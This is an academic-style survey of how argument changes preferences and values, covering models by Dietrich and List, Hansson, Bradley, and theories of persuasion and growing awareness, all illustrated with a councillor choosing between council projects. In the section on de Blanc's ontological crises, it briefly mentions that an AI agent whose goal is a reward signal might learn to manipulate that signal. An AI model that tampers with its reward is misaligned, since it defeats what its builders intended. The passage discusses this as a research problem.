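One voter attends a political debate before she hears about any corruption. She treats both social policies and conservatism as relevant because this lets her value R at 9, more than she could get by ignoring either. She then learns that R is corrupt. If she counted corruption, her favourite would be D, at only 5, so she ignores the corruption and still prefers R.

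The other voter hears about the corruption first. If she lets it count, D is worth 1 to her and R is worth −5. Her favourite would then be worth 1 instead of 0, so she lets it count. When she later attends the debate, she lets convictions count as well, and prefers D by 5 to 4. Both voters are now aware of the same three attributes, but they support opposing candidates.

The same thing could happen to the councillor, which would let whoever sets the order of speakers decide the result. Suppose the pool's popularity is worth 9 to her and the bus's is worth 4, while a likely overspend takes 5 from the pool and a small saving adds 1 to the bus. If she follows the voters' rule and the debate opens with the number of users, she settles on the pool and then disregards the overspend. If it opens with the overspend, she ends up with the bus.

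This is path dependence, in which hearing the same arguments in a different order leaves a person with different preferences. It also suggests a test of this account against the belief-only view, because a Bayesian reaches the same beliefs whatever order the evidence comes in. An experimenter could give two groups the same speeches in opposite orders and measure both their beliefs and their votes. If their votes differed but their beliefs did not, that would be evidence against the belief-only view.

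But the voters end up disagreeing only because each can question just the attributes that came up most recently. If the second voter could reconsider corruption after the debate, she would stop counting it and support R, as the first voter does, since R would then be worth 9 to her and D is worth only 5. People who share a meta-preference and can question every attribute at once will choose the same vector, whatever order they heard the arguments in. The order therefore matters less for someone who reconsiders everything before voting, though in this example doing so leads both voters to ignore corruption.

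### Whether the fixed part is a finding

In both models, preferences change while something else stays fixed. Dietrich and List fix the weighing relation, and Boissonnet and colleagues fix the ordering of attributes and the meta-preference. The theorems show which patterns of preference a fixed weighing could produce, but they don't establish that anyone's weighing is fixed. Finding out whether people's preferences follow those patterns takes evidence.

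How much we could learn from that evidence depends on how we read the axioms, and Dietrich and List allow two readings. On the first, the axioms are psychological claims, and an experiment could refute them if the experimenter had an independent way of finding out what motivates someone. On the second, they are rules for describing people correctly. If the councillor is not indifferent between two projects that the theorist has described as having the same motivating properties, the theorist has missed a property and must look for it. Her weighing relation then never changes, because the theorist always attributes the change to something else, much as Stigler and Becker always attribute it to prices or information.

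Boissonnet and colleagues say they keep the weighing fixed because almost any sequence of choices would fit the model if it could change. They consider an employer who stops counting gender to avoid discrimination, then counts it again when an affirmative action policy is introduced. They would add the policy as another attribute and say that she values gender and the policy together differently from gender alone, not that her taste for gender has changed. They also ask researchers to settle the list of attributes before looking at the choices, because otherwise a researcher could make the model fit by adding attributes afterwards.

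This is a good reason for a modeller to start with a fixed weighing, but it doesn't show that the councillor's weighing was fixed. Suppose the check with the two clinics shows that access already counted for her before the debate, but that she ranked it below popularity, and afterwards she ranks it above. The simplest description is that she now weighs the two differently. To keep the weighing fixed, a theorist has to find another property that began to motivate her, such as the risk that passengers will miss treatment. That explanation may be right, and another pair of projects could test it. If no such property turns up, she has violated Restricted Reversals, and Boissonnet and colleagues accept that such a violation may mean the ordering of attributes has changed.

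Even a dramatic change of values can be consistent with a fixed weighing relation if the theorist chooses suitable properties. Dietrich and List note that judging a society by its worst-off member and judging it by its best-off member can involve the same weighing relation, in which more is better, applied to different properties. The councillor who comes to care most about the worst off could therefore have kept her old weighing relation, though most people would still say, rightly, that her values had changed.

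Dietrich and List also describe the weighing relation in a way that most economists would find more comfortable, as a fixed preference over options as the agent perceives them. Someone who sees no difference between a caffè latte and a flat white is indifferent between them, and may come to prefer one when he notices how they differ. The two descriptions give the same predictions, and Dietrich and List think psychologists may have to decide between them.

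In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel study a different way in which choices can change while a preference stays fixed, modelling a person who chooses as if she were gradually discovering what she prefers. On this reading, the councillor's vote for the pool would have been a beginner's mistake. They describe the evidence for such discovery as mixed, though in several experiments people's choices became more rational with experience. If the councillor kept switching whenever someone changed the subject, it would be hard to argue that she was discovering a preference.

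### Emphasis, gaps and foresight

Treating a feature as either relevant or irrelevant is crude, because the councillor may have cared a little about access before the debate and a lot afterwards. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) models deliberation that shifts an agent's emphasis towards one of two fixed dimensions without requiring her to ignore the other. If the emphasis keeps moving the same way and the options stay the same, each switch gives the agent an option that is better on the emphasised dimension and worse on the other, and she never returns to an option she has abandoned. A councillor whose emphasis moved steadily towards access might go from the pool to a minibus and then to the bus, but a return to the pool would refute the model.

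Incomplete preferences are a problem for both of the earlier models. Boissonnet and colleagues require the recruiter to have a complete ranking in every period. Dietrich and List state their theorem for complete rankings, but say their approach can also handle incomplete ones, which would come from gaps in the weighing relation. Suppose the councillor has never settled how access compares with popularity. While only popularity motivates her, she prefers the pool. When the debate makes access motivate her too, she no longer ranks the two projects, so an argument has removed a preference without replacing it. If she then thinks it over and decides that access matters more, she has filled a gap in her weighing relation, and a model that keeps the relation fixed can't describe how she did it.

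Boissonnet and colleagues acknowledge that the people in their model are also short-sighted. Each adopts the best set of attributes within reach without considering that she may change it later. They contrast their model with Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences, in which people do anticipate such changes. Dietrich and List's alcoholic can foresee what will motivate him inside the bar, so he stays out. A councillor with the same foresight might leave the chamber before a moving speech or make sure to hear it. To explain her choice, we would need to know whether she wants to become someone who cares about access.

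## The view that argument changes the categories in which options are described

Before the debate, the councillor classed the bus as a convenience, like evening parking. By the end she classes it as a need, like the ambulance service. She has always thought a council should meet needs before paying for conveniences, so she can switch to favouring the bus without giving up that principle.

A speaker can change how listeners categorise an option by redefining a word. In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, which settles what it applies to, from its emotive meaning, the praise or blame it conveys. In a persuasive definition, the speaker changes the descriptive meaning but keeps the emotive meaning, so that listeners transfer their approval to whatever the word now describes. The speaker may do this without realising it.

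*Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, from the French national research centre CNRS, retells Stevenson's example of two people discussing a friend. One mentions the friend's poor education, his conversation and his lack of subtlety, and concludes that he has no culture. The other replies that he is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a far deeper culture than many people. The two may agree on every fact about the friend, but the second speaker has kept the praise in "culture" and attached it to different qualities. A cruder case is the drinker who explains that true temperance means claret at every meal and three double whiskies after dinner. Stevenson also described the reverse, a "persuasive quasi-definition", in which the word still applies to the same things but the speaker changes how people feel about them.

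A speaker in the council chamber might define a real need as anything residents have come to rely on. This definition drops the councillor's old test of serious harm, so the bus counts as a need even if every passenger could easily take a taxi. If she gives it the priority she has always given to needs, she switches. Another speaker might leave her definition alone and show that some passengers would miss dialysis without the bus. She would then also call the bus a need, but because she had learned something about it.

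### Borrowing a verdict from a similar case

Economists have modelled how a label can change someone's judgment of a thing without telling her anything about it. *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion* (Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2008) presents a model in which people group situations into categories and interpret information the same way throughout a category. One shampoo maker advertised with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle", although its spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. People like silky hair, and they carried that approval over to silk in shampoo. Mullainathan and colleagues call this transference. In what they call framing, the persuader changes which category people use. Customers knew that the car rental firm Avis was smaller than Hertz, and they could have seen it as a loser. The slogan "We try harder" led them to see it as an underdog, so being second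 counted in its favour.

Suppose the councillor is judging the quality q of the bus service, which is situation 0. She can group it with running a business (situation 1) or with providing health care (situation 2), but not with both. She picks whichever category is more likely given the public information r and the speaker's message m. If i is the other situation in that category C, her estimate is

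E_C[q | r, m] = p(0 | C) × E[q | r, m, 0] + p(i | C) × E[q | r, m, i].

The first term is what the information really indicates about the bus, and the second is what it would indicate in the other situation. Suppose everyone knows the bus loses money, and this has no bearing on how good a bus service is, so the first term is 0. In a business, losing money is a bad sign and counts as −6. In health care it is a good sign and counts as 4, because clinics that lose money often treat people nobody else will. If the two situations in a category have equal weight, her estimate is −3 when she thinks of the bus as a business and 2 when she thinks of it as health care. A speaker may be able to move her from one estimate to the other just by saying "patients" instead of "customers". A Bayesian who judged the bus on its own would stay at 0.

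This is another way to explain persuasion that predictably moves people in one direction. The councillor need not trust the speaker, either. Mullainathan and colleagues proved that listeners who know the persuader's strategy arrive at the same estimates as listeners who take the message at face value, because they all misread what the message indicates. (The proof relies on fixed weights for the two situations.)

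They cite experiments in which categories affected judgment. In one, people preferred down jackets with "alpine class fill" even after the experimenters told them this feature was irrelevant. In another, people underestimated the difference in average temperature between two days in the same month and overestimated it for days in neighbouring months. Neither result shows a change in what anyone wanted. The councillor in this model wants good services throughout and misjudges which ones are good, so the model is compatible with Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes.

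### Adopting the interpretation that fits best

A persuader can also regroup facts that the listener already has. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study speakers who offer a way of interpreting known data, which they call a model. It specifies how likely the data would be in each possible state of the world. The listener has a default model d and adopts the speaker's model m if it makes the data at least as likely, given her prior beliefs μ₀:

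Pr(h | m, μ₀) ≥ Pr(h | d, μ₀),

where h is the history of what has happened. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, using the model she has adopted.

In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially thinks that every chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely. By default, she assumes that the same chance applied to all five companies, so she gives the sixth a 4/7 (57 per cent) probability of succeeding. The entrepreneur wants her to believe that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies are relevant. She would then give the sixth a probability of 4/5 (80 per cent).

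Under her default, the probability of two failures followed by three successes, averaged over all the chances she considers possible, is 1/60, or 1.7 per cent. Under the entrepreneur's model, two failures have a probability of 1/3 and three successes a probability of 1/4, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. She adopts the entrepreneur's model because it fits the results better, even if her default was true. A bus campaigner could do the same with a route that missed its passenger target for two years and then met it for three, by putting the first two years in a separate class called "the old timetable".

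The same rule limits how far a speaker can change someone's beliefs, because interpretations that fit the data better change beliefs less. Schwartzstein and Sunderam imagine a broker selling a fund that did well last year. The customer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the fund is good. By default, he believes that a good fund has a 75 per cent chance of a strong year and a bad fund a 25 per cent chance. A strong year therefore has a probability of 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35, and it raises his belief that the fund is good to 0.15/0.35, or 43 per cent. If the broker claims that only good funds have strong years, a strong year has a probability of at most 0.2, so the customer rejects the claim because it fits worse than his default. The most persuasive claim he will accept is that good funds always have strong years and bad ones have them 18.75 per cent of the time. This fits exactly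 as well as his default and raises his belief to 0.2/0.35, or 57 per cent.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also found that when persuaders compete, the data tends to have little effect on what listeners believe. Each persuader has to offer a model that fits the data better than his rival's, and under a model that fits very closely, the data is too unsurprising to change anyone's mind. A debate with campaigners on both sides may therefore move the councillor less than one unopposed speech would. These results assume that listeners cannot come up with their own interpretations and do not allow for the fact that the speaker chose his interpretation after seeing the data. The campaigner would be less persuasive if the councillor asked him how many other ways of dividing the five years he had tried.

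### Possibilities she had not thought of

Sometimes a debate gives the councillor a distinction or an option that she could not have expressed before. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe two ways in which awareness grows, with the example of a person wondering what film the cinema will show tonight. The person has considered French and German films, and thrillers and comedies. Realising that the language could be easy or hard to follow splits existing possibilities, which they call refinement. Realising that the film could be a drama adds a possibility, which they call expansion. The usual Bayesian rule covers neither, because it only revises probabilities for things the person has already considered.

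Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for such cases. When new possibilities appear, the old ones give up some of their probability to make room, but the ratios between them stay the same. If s and t are old possibilities, π is the old probability and π′ the new one, then

π′(s) / π′(t) = π(s) / π(t).

In ordinary Bayesian learning, some possibilities drop out and the rest keep their ratios, and here the same thing happens in reverse.

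Suppose the councillor has thought of three things that passengers might do if the bus route closed. A nurse then tells the council that passengers might call ambulances to get to routine appointments, which the councillor had never considered.

| If the bus closes, passengers | Value to her | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| get lifts | −1 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| take taxis | −3 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
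| miss appointments | −20 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| call ambulances | v | not considered | 0.2 |

Before the nurse speaks, closing the bus has an expected value of −0.6 − 0.9 − 2 = −3.5. If closing the pool is worth −5, she closes the bus. After the nurse speaks, closing the bus is worth −2.8 + 0.2v. She still closes the bus if v is −2, which gives −3.2, but closes the pool if v is −15, which gives −5.8. She keeps the ratios 6 : 3 : 1 in both cases, so the rule does not determine which project she should fund.

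It leaves open both the probability of the new possibility and v. Karni and Vierø accept the first gap, pointing out that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply anyone's starting probabilities either. As for v, they assume that her attitudes to gambles over the old outcomes stay the same, so −1, −3 and −20 still hold relative to one another, but this assumption covers only outcomes she already knew about. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster complained that a complete map of a consumer's preferences among the existing goods revealed nothing about her preferences once a new good appeared. Karni and Vierø quote him and reply that their theory does carry some information across, which is true, but that information does not include a value for the ambulances. Karni and Vierø (2014) later assign a utility to outcomes that a person cannot yet describe, based on how she chooses when she expects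 to discover something, but she would still have to decide what the ambulances are worth once the nurse had described them.

The ratios may also change. Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require keeping them, because becoming aware of something new can change how a person understands her old possibilities. The nurse's remark might make the councillor realise how few passengers have relatives who drive, and then lifts should lose more probability than taxis. A defender of the rule could reply that the councillor has taken two separate steps, adding a possibility and then learning from it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, similarly separates the process into stages, arguing that we need an account of how a person revises the set of possibilities before we can state a rule for extending her beliefs to the new ones. Schipper (2025) shows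 that someone who slightly doubts her original probabilities may abandon them altogether when she becomes aware of something new, and suggests that this may suit transformative experiences better.

### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

The problem of valuing new items gets worse when an agent's whole way of describing the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its model of the world but its goal refers to things in the old one. He imagines a machine that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them.

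Programmers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of the machine's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the machine's model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build a machine care about what it does to the world, and the signal is only a stand-in that the machine might learn to manipulate.

He proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's instead. The agent's utility function U applies only to states of the old model, O₀. The programmer looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model, O₁, into a probability distribution over states of O₀. The agent then values a new state at the average utility under that distribution, written U∘φ.

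To find φ, he also uses a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. It should come close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. His description amounts to choosing φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

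Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and A contains the probabilities of each sensor reading. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over states, and measures how badly its second set of probabilities approximates its first.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of his program matched the two ends with the old ends, matched the second and fourth cells with the old second and third, and split the middle cell about equally between those two. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people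 would expect. The result is stranger for other goals, such as standing in the old second cell. An agent with that goal would value the new middle cell about half as much as the new second one, although partial success was impossible before.

De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, requires the same sensors and actions in both models, and takes too much computation for large models. It also restricts what an agent can come to value. Because U∘φ averages old utilities, no new state can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst. If the councillor valued the ambulances this way, v would have to lie between −20 and −1, depending on which old outcomes they most resembled. She would switch to the bus if v fell below −11, but she could not conclude that a hospital with no free ambulances was worse than anything she had imagined before, though people seem to make discoveries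 like that.

### Discovery or renaming

De Blanc requires that if two models have the same structure and differ only in their labels, the translation should match them state for state, so that each state keeps its value. By this standard, a new name alone should never change a ranking. If the councillor expects the same consequences from closing the bus as before, and ranks it higher only because it is now called a need, she has applied the evaluation attached to that word to something that may not merit it.

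She can check this by restating the speaker's claim without the word. "Some passengers will miss dialysis" still gives her a reason to fund the bus. "Residents have come to rely on it" gives her a weaker one, which applies equally to the pool. She can also ask why she gave needs priority. If it was because people suffer serious harm when their needs aren't met, she has the same reason to put the bus first if passengers would miss dialysis, but not if residents merely rely on it. The silk in the shampoo fails this check, because people like silky hair for how it looks and feels, and silk in the bottle affects neither.

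New distinctions are harder to test. Suppose the councillor had counted passengers without separating those who choose the bus from those who have no other way to travel. Once she can make that distinction, she may rank the bus higher even if her forecast of passenger numbers stays the same. Dietrich and List describe a similar change in motivating properties, but here she could not have named the property beforehand. An interviewer could distinguish the two cases by asking her before the debate to sort the passengers into groups. If she separated these two groups unprompted, she already had the distinction, though the debate may have made her care about it.

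Renaming something can also be a compressed argument. The person who called the friend cultured might add that we admire culture as a sign of a rich inner life, and that imagination is better evidence of one than literary references are. Stevenson, who drew a sharp line between facts and values, would have said the speaker was redirecting an attitude. Someone who thinks evaluations can be correct could reply that the speaker had discovered what was worth admiring all along. Restating the claim without the word "cultured" shows whether the speaker has given a reason, but the two sides could still disagree about whether a good reason of this kind reveals a fact.

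Whether the councillor's values count as stable depends on how we identify them. She may sincerely say "needs before conveniences" both before and after the debate, even though the speakers have changed which projects she considers needs. We would find no change if we asked only whether she still held the principle, but if we asked her to sort twenty council services into needs and conveniences before and after the debate, half of them might switch categories.

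## The view that preferences themselves are revised

The councillor may have learned nothing from the debate, noticed no new feature of the bus and kept all her categories, and still have ended up ranking the bus above the pool. Some philosophers accept that preferences can change like this, and ask which of her other preferences must also change for her to stay consistent.

*Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli 2023) argues that fundamental preferences do change, partly because they depend on the brain. Heroin alters the brain, so it would be surprising if it affected only the price of what Stigler and Becker called euphoria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that self-restraint is hard to understand unless wants can change, since a person who curbs an appetite is trying to alter what he will want later. But argument works differently from a drug, and these examples leave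 open how often it changes fundamental preferences.

### Fitting in one new preference

Suppose the council could also spend the money on a park, and the councillor initially ranks the pool first, the park second and the bus third. During the debate she comes to rank the bus above the pool. If she changes nothing else, her preferences form a cycle, with the pool above the park, the park above the bus and the bus above the pool.

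In 1995 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a model of how to repair a ranking after a change like this. He adapted it from a theory of belief change called AGM after its inventors, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Hansson represents a ranking as a set of pairs, each placing one option above another. The councillor starts with three pairs: pool over park, park over bus, and pool over bus.

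Her whole state of mind is a set of such rankings, because she may not have settled on one. She has a preference only if every ranking in the set contains it. Suppose she remembers judging last year that either the pool or the park was better than the bus, but has forgotten which. One ranking in the set puts only the pool above the bus, and another puts only the park above it. Both rankings put something above the bus, but she does not yet prefer the pool to the bus or the park to the bus.

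Hansson describes four operations on a state of mind:

- revision adds a preference, such as "bus above pool";
- contraction removes one, as when she stops ranking the pool above the bus without reversing them;
- addition brings in a new option, such as a minibus on request, which she may not have been aware of before;
- subtraction takes an option away, perhaps because the council has sold the land for the park.

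Even a contraction can require her to give up more than one preference. If she stops ranking the pool above the bus but still ranks the pool above the park and the park above the bus, transitivity implies the old preference again, so she must also give up one of the other two. A speaker who only makes her doubt one comparison may therefore lead her to give up another that nobody mentioned.

### The rule of least change

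When she accepts "bus above pool", three strict rankings would restore transitivity.

| New ranking | Pairs she reverses |
|---|---|
| bus, pool, park | pool and bus; park and bus |
| park, bus, pool | pool and bus; pool and park |
| bus, park, pool | all three |

Hansson's rule is to choose the ranking that differs least from the old one. This excludes the last ranking, which reverses three pairs, while the others reverse two each. (The published distances are 4, 4 and 6 because each reversal removes one pair from the set and adds another.) The other two rankings tie, and her vote depends on which one she adopts. She funds the bus if her new ranking is bus, pool, park, but if it is park, bus, pool, she funds the park, even though she accepted only that the bus is better than the pool.

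To break such ties, Hansson adds a priority index, which lists the options whose rank the experience has opened to change. If the speakers talked about hospital appointments, the index lists the bus, which moves to the top and leaves the pool above the park. If they talked about the pool's leaking roof, it lists the pool, which drops to the bottom and leaves the park first. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, instead describes the index as a list of preferences to change last. Either way, the theorist has to supply it, because the original ranking doesn't show which option the speakers opened to change.

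An experimenter could test whether people revise in this way by asking them to rank all three projects before and after hearing speeches about only the bus. Under the rule, the pool should stay above the park, so if many people reversed those two, they would not be following it.

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons why a rational person should follow it. First, revising preferences takes effort, both to work out what is consistent and to live by the result. Living by it is hard because some preferences, such as appetites, keep influencing people who have resolved to give them up. Second, a preference may preserve the conclusion of reasoning that the person has since forgotten. Third, people need fairly steady preferences to make long-term plans and, to some extent, to remain who they are.

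These reasons count only against needless change. On Grüne-Yanoff's principle, a person may keep a preference until she has reasons against it at least as good as her reasons for it. He gives the example of two similar options and one that differs from both. If the pool and the park are both for leisure, and the councillor comes to rank the bus above the pool, the similarity gives her a reason to rank the bus above the park too. Grüne-Yanoff takes this kind of reason to support reversing all three pairs, but that seems to be a mistake. The similarity gives her no reason to stop ranking the pool above the park, and if she keeps that preference, her new ranking is bus, pool, park, which reverses two pairs. So the similarity breaks the tie, but Hansson's model has no easy way to include it, because the priority index can't express a rule like "if the bus overtakes the pool, it must overtake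 the park".

Counting pairs also gives every comparison the same weight. Reversing a preference for hospitals over golf courses counts the same as reversing one between two designs of park bench. Someone who thinks the councillor should protect her deepest values has to put them in the priority index explicitly.

### A comparison she never made

The models treat having no preference differently from having one, and this can affect what a later argument does. Grüne-Yanoff compares two agents who agree on every comparison that both have made. In terms of the council, the councillor ranks the pool above the park, the park above the bus, and the pool above the bus. Her colleague ranks the pool above the park and the park above the bus, but has never compared the pool with the bus. (This means relaxing transitivity, so that a person may lack a preference her other preferences imply, as long as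 she has no cycles.)

Now a speaker persuades both of them that the bus is better than the park, and a later speaker persuades them that the park is better than the pool. The colleague can accept both claims without giving anything up. The councillor can't, because she still ranks the pool above the bus. To accept the second claim, she has to drop either that preference, which leaves her with the order bus, park, pool, or her new preference for the bus over the park, which leaves her with park, pool, bus.

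If she had heard the speakers in the opposite order, she might have had to give up the preference "park above pool" instead. Hansson's revision always accepts the latest preference and adjusts the rest around it, so the same two speeches can lead to different rankings. This is another form of path dependence, and it doesn't require the short-sighted voters that Boissonnet and colleagues needed.

### Desires for how the world should be

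Richard Bradley gives a Bayesian account of the same process. In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), he treats a change of preference as a matter of judgement and making up one's mind, not as a mechanical result of intrinsic desires and new information. He assigns a probability p and a desirability v to each proposition, such as "the council renovates the pool" or "someone has no way to reach the hospital". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities.

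A debate may change her attitudes to a few propositions directly. Call them A₁, A₂ and so on, and suppose that exactly one of them is true. Bradley's rule, which he calls generalised conditioning, then gives her new attitudes to any other proposition X, with a star marking the new values:

p\*(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) × p\*(Aᵢ)

v\*(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p\*(Aᵢ | X)

The equation for probability extends Bayes's rule to uncertain evidence. Suppose A₁ is "someone is stranded" and A₂ is "nobody is". The councillor thinks the probability that a patient will miss dialysis is 0.4 if someone is stranded and 0 otherwise. If the debate raises her probability of A₁ from 0.3 to 0.6, her probability of a missed dialysis rises from 0.12 to 0.24.

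Under the equation for desirability, a change in what she cares about can change how desirable she finds each option. Suppose the debate leaves her probabilities alone but lowers the desirability of someone being stranded by 30. She thinks there is a 0.5 probability that someone will be stranded if the council renovates the pool. Before the debate, she valued the pool at 20 with someone stranded and 80 with nobody stranded, or 50 on average. The 20 now becomes −10, and the average falls to 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 80 = 35. The same calculation applies to the park and the bus. The last column of the table shows the results if she had instead come to care more about traffic outside the school, and the desirability of that traffic had fallen by 20.

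| | Chance someone is stranded | Chance of traffic | Value before | If she minds stranding more | If she minds traffic more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50 | 35 | 34 |
| Park | 0.5 | 0.1 | 45 | 30 | 43 |
| Bus | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 37 | 38 |

In both cases she now ranks the bus above the pool. But concern about stranding leads to the ranking bus, pool, park, and concern about traffic leads to park, bus, pool. We could not choose between these two rankings by least change alone. Once we know which underlying attitude changed, we can use Bradley's equations to place the park without a priority index.

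The equations hold only if the debate doesn't change her conditional preferences. For example, she must rank the projects as she did before on the supposition that someone is stranded. Bradley explained in *Conditional desirability* that such a conditional attitude is part of what she wants now and comes from considering the possibility that the supposition is true. It is not a forecast of what she would want if she learned that it was true.

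Grüne-Yanoff objects that people often begin with a change in a single comparison and have no underlying attitude to report. He imagines a lunch menu of 23 dishes and a customer who notices that he has changed his mind about two of them. If the dishes are the propositions A₁, A₂ and so on, the equation for desirability reduces to each dish's new value being equal to itself. To use it, the customer must already know how much he now likes all 23 dishes, which is what he wanted to find out. The objection is fair in this case, but a councillor who has spent an evening listening to speeches about stranded patients can probably say more about what moved her.

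Grüne-Yanoff also tried adding a rule of least change to Bradley's model, and found that the result depends on how one measures change. Counting the options whose value changes rules out the complete reversal of the three-option ranking, as does counting the pairs that are reversed. Adding up the sizes of the changes in value, on the scale he used, puts all three possible rankings at the same distance from the old one. If a fourth option, such as a library, is ranked last, moving the pool from first place to below it changes the value of only one option but reverses three pairs. Grüne-Yanoff prefers to count pairs because he thinks they determine how hard a revision is. That would be right if people store their preferences as separate comparisons, but if they store something like scores, moving one score might be the smaller change.

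A more general difficulty is that Bradley's rule can fit any change of mind. As Grüne-Yanoff reports, generalised conditioning on some set of propositions can lead from any state of mind to any other. A theorist who wants to test the model therefore has to settle the propositions before the debate, as with Boissonnet and colleagues' attributes.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

*Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) connects the two approaches. It presents a theory of least change in which some preferences serve as trusted anchors, and applies it to an agent who learns that an event has occurred. If the anchors are her conditional preferences, together with her preferences between options whose outcomes don't depend on events, the only admissible new ranking is the one Bayes's rule gives. If she anchors certain unconditional preferences instead, she may have to revise her conditional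 ones, and her new ranking can then differ from the Bayesian one.

For example, the councillor may start with the preferences "pool above bus" and "if many residents depend on the bus, bus above pool", and then learn that many do. If she anchors the conditional preference, she switches to the bus, as the Bayesian councillor did after reading the report. If she anchors "pool above bus", she keeps that ranking, but only by giving up her belief that heavy use would make the bus the better choice. People who care more about their conclusion than about their reasons probably do this quite often.

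### Several rankings in one mind

Bradley represents an undecided person as a group of "avatars", each with its own probabilities and desirabilities. The person prefers one option to another only if all her avatars do. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a student, Rory, who has one avatar that values a biology course at 10 and a sociology course at 5, and another with the values reversed, so she has no preference between the courses. If she settles on biology, she loses the second avatar. A debate could likewise leave the councillor undecided by giving her a second avatar that ranks the bus first, and a later speech could remove either avatar.

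Strohmaier and Messerli warn against taking avatars for real parts of the mind, since even one complete set of probabilities and desirabilities is a lot for a mind to hold. Avatars are also less flexible than Hansson's sets of pairs. Every avatar assigns a number to every option, so if all of them put the pool above the park and the park above the bus, they all put the pool above the bus. The model therefore cannot represent the colleague who has never compared the pool with the bus. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* assumed more definite attitudes, but a companion article, *Bayesian update rules and minimal change preference revision* (2026), extends the theory to imprecise ones. It argues that imprecision can have different sources, which can warrant different responses to the same news.

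### Suggestions and commands

In 2007, the logicians Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu took a different approach with a dynamic preference logic, in which an utterance reorders possible worlds. Suppose the councillor's ranking of worlds, from best to worst, is: no bus and low taxes; bus and low taxes; no bus and high taxes; bus and high taxes. If she takes "keep the bus" as a command, every world with the bus moves above every world without it, and the order within each group stays the same. She now prefers the bus with high taxes to no bus with low taxes. If she takes it as a suggestion, she drops only her preferences for worlds without the bus over worlds with it. She still prefers the bus with low taxes to no bus with high taxes, but no longer has a preference between keeping and losing the bus if taxes are the same. The logic therefore distinguishes persuading her from only unsettling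 her preferences. She decides whether to treat a speaker's words as a command, a suggestion or nothing at all before any reordering takes place.

### What the models take as given

All of these models begin after something has changed. Hansson starts with a new preference, Bradley with a new probability or desirability, and van Benthem and Liu with an utterance that she has accepted. None of them explains why the speech about dialysis changed her mind and the one about bus shelters did not. They also treat good and bad causes of a change alike. If a hypnotist had made her rank the bus above the pool, she would have the same two smallest repairs to choose from.

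Consistency requirements do help to explain one kind of argument. A speaker might point out that a councillor ranks the bus above the park and the park above the pool, so she ought to rank the bus above the pool. She may never have compared those two, and she acquires the preference by seeing that her other preferences commit her to it. But she could instead give up one of those other preferences, so a speaker who relies on consistency can force her to change something but can't control what she changes.

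Under Hansson's revision, the agent can't refuse the new preference either. In Grüne-Yanoff's account, incorporating it takes priority over keeping the old ones. Yet a sensible person might reject "bus above pool" because accepting it would overturn too much else that she believes in. To model this, we need some way to weigh the new preference against the old ones.

Strohmaier and Messerli propose a theory in which preferences themselves are revised. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both see a patient die and learn nothing new about either subject from it. Doyle switches to physics, and Paris stays. Strohmaier and Messerli explain the difference by commitment, which determines how intense an experience has to be to change a preference. They distinguish commitment from the strength of the preference. Most people would make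 little effort to have $1,010 in the bank instead of $1,000, but it would take something like a conversion to a religion of poverty to reverse that preference. A fickle lover has a strong preference but little commitment, wanting one person desperately on Monday and another by Wednesday.

This distinction is useful for asking whether values are stable, because we can infer little about how easily the councillor will abandon the pool from how much she cares about it. But commitment can fail to explain why a preference lasts. On one reading that Strohmaier and Messerli allow, commitment is just the robustness of the preference, so saying that Paris stayed because she was committed is like saying that a plate survived because it wasn't fragile. To explain why she stayed, they would need to measure her commitment before the patient died.

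Defenders of the formal models can reply that logic was never meant to explain why people change their minds. Deductive logic shows what follows from premises without establishing that the premises are true, and this is not usually considered a flaw. Similarly, Bayes's rule does not supply the evidence. Bradley's word "kinematics" comes from the branch of physics that describes motion, while another branch studies the forces that cause it. On this view, psychologists would find out which speeches move people, and moral philosophers would judge whether those speeches should move them.

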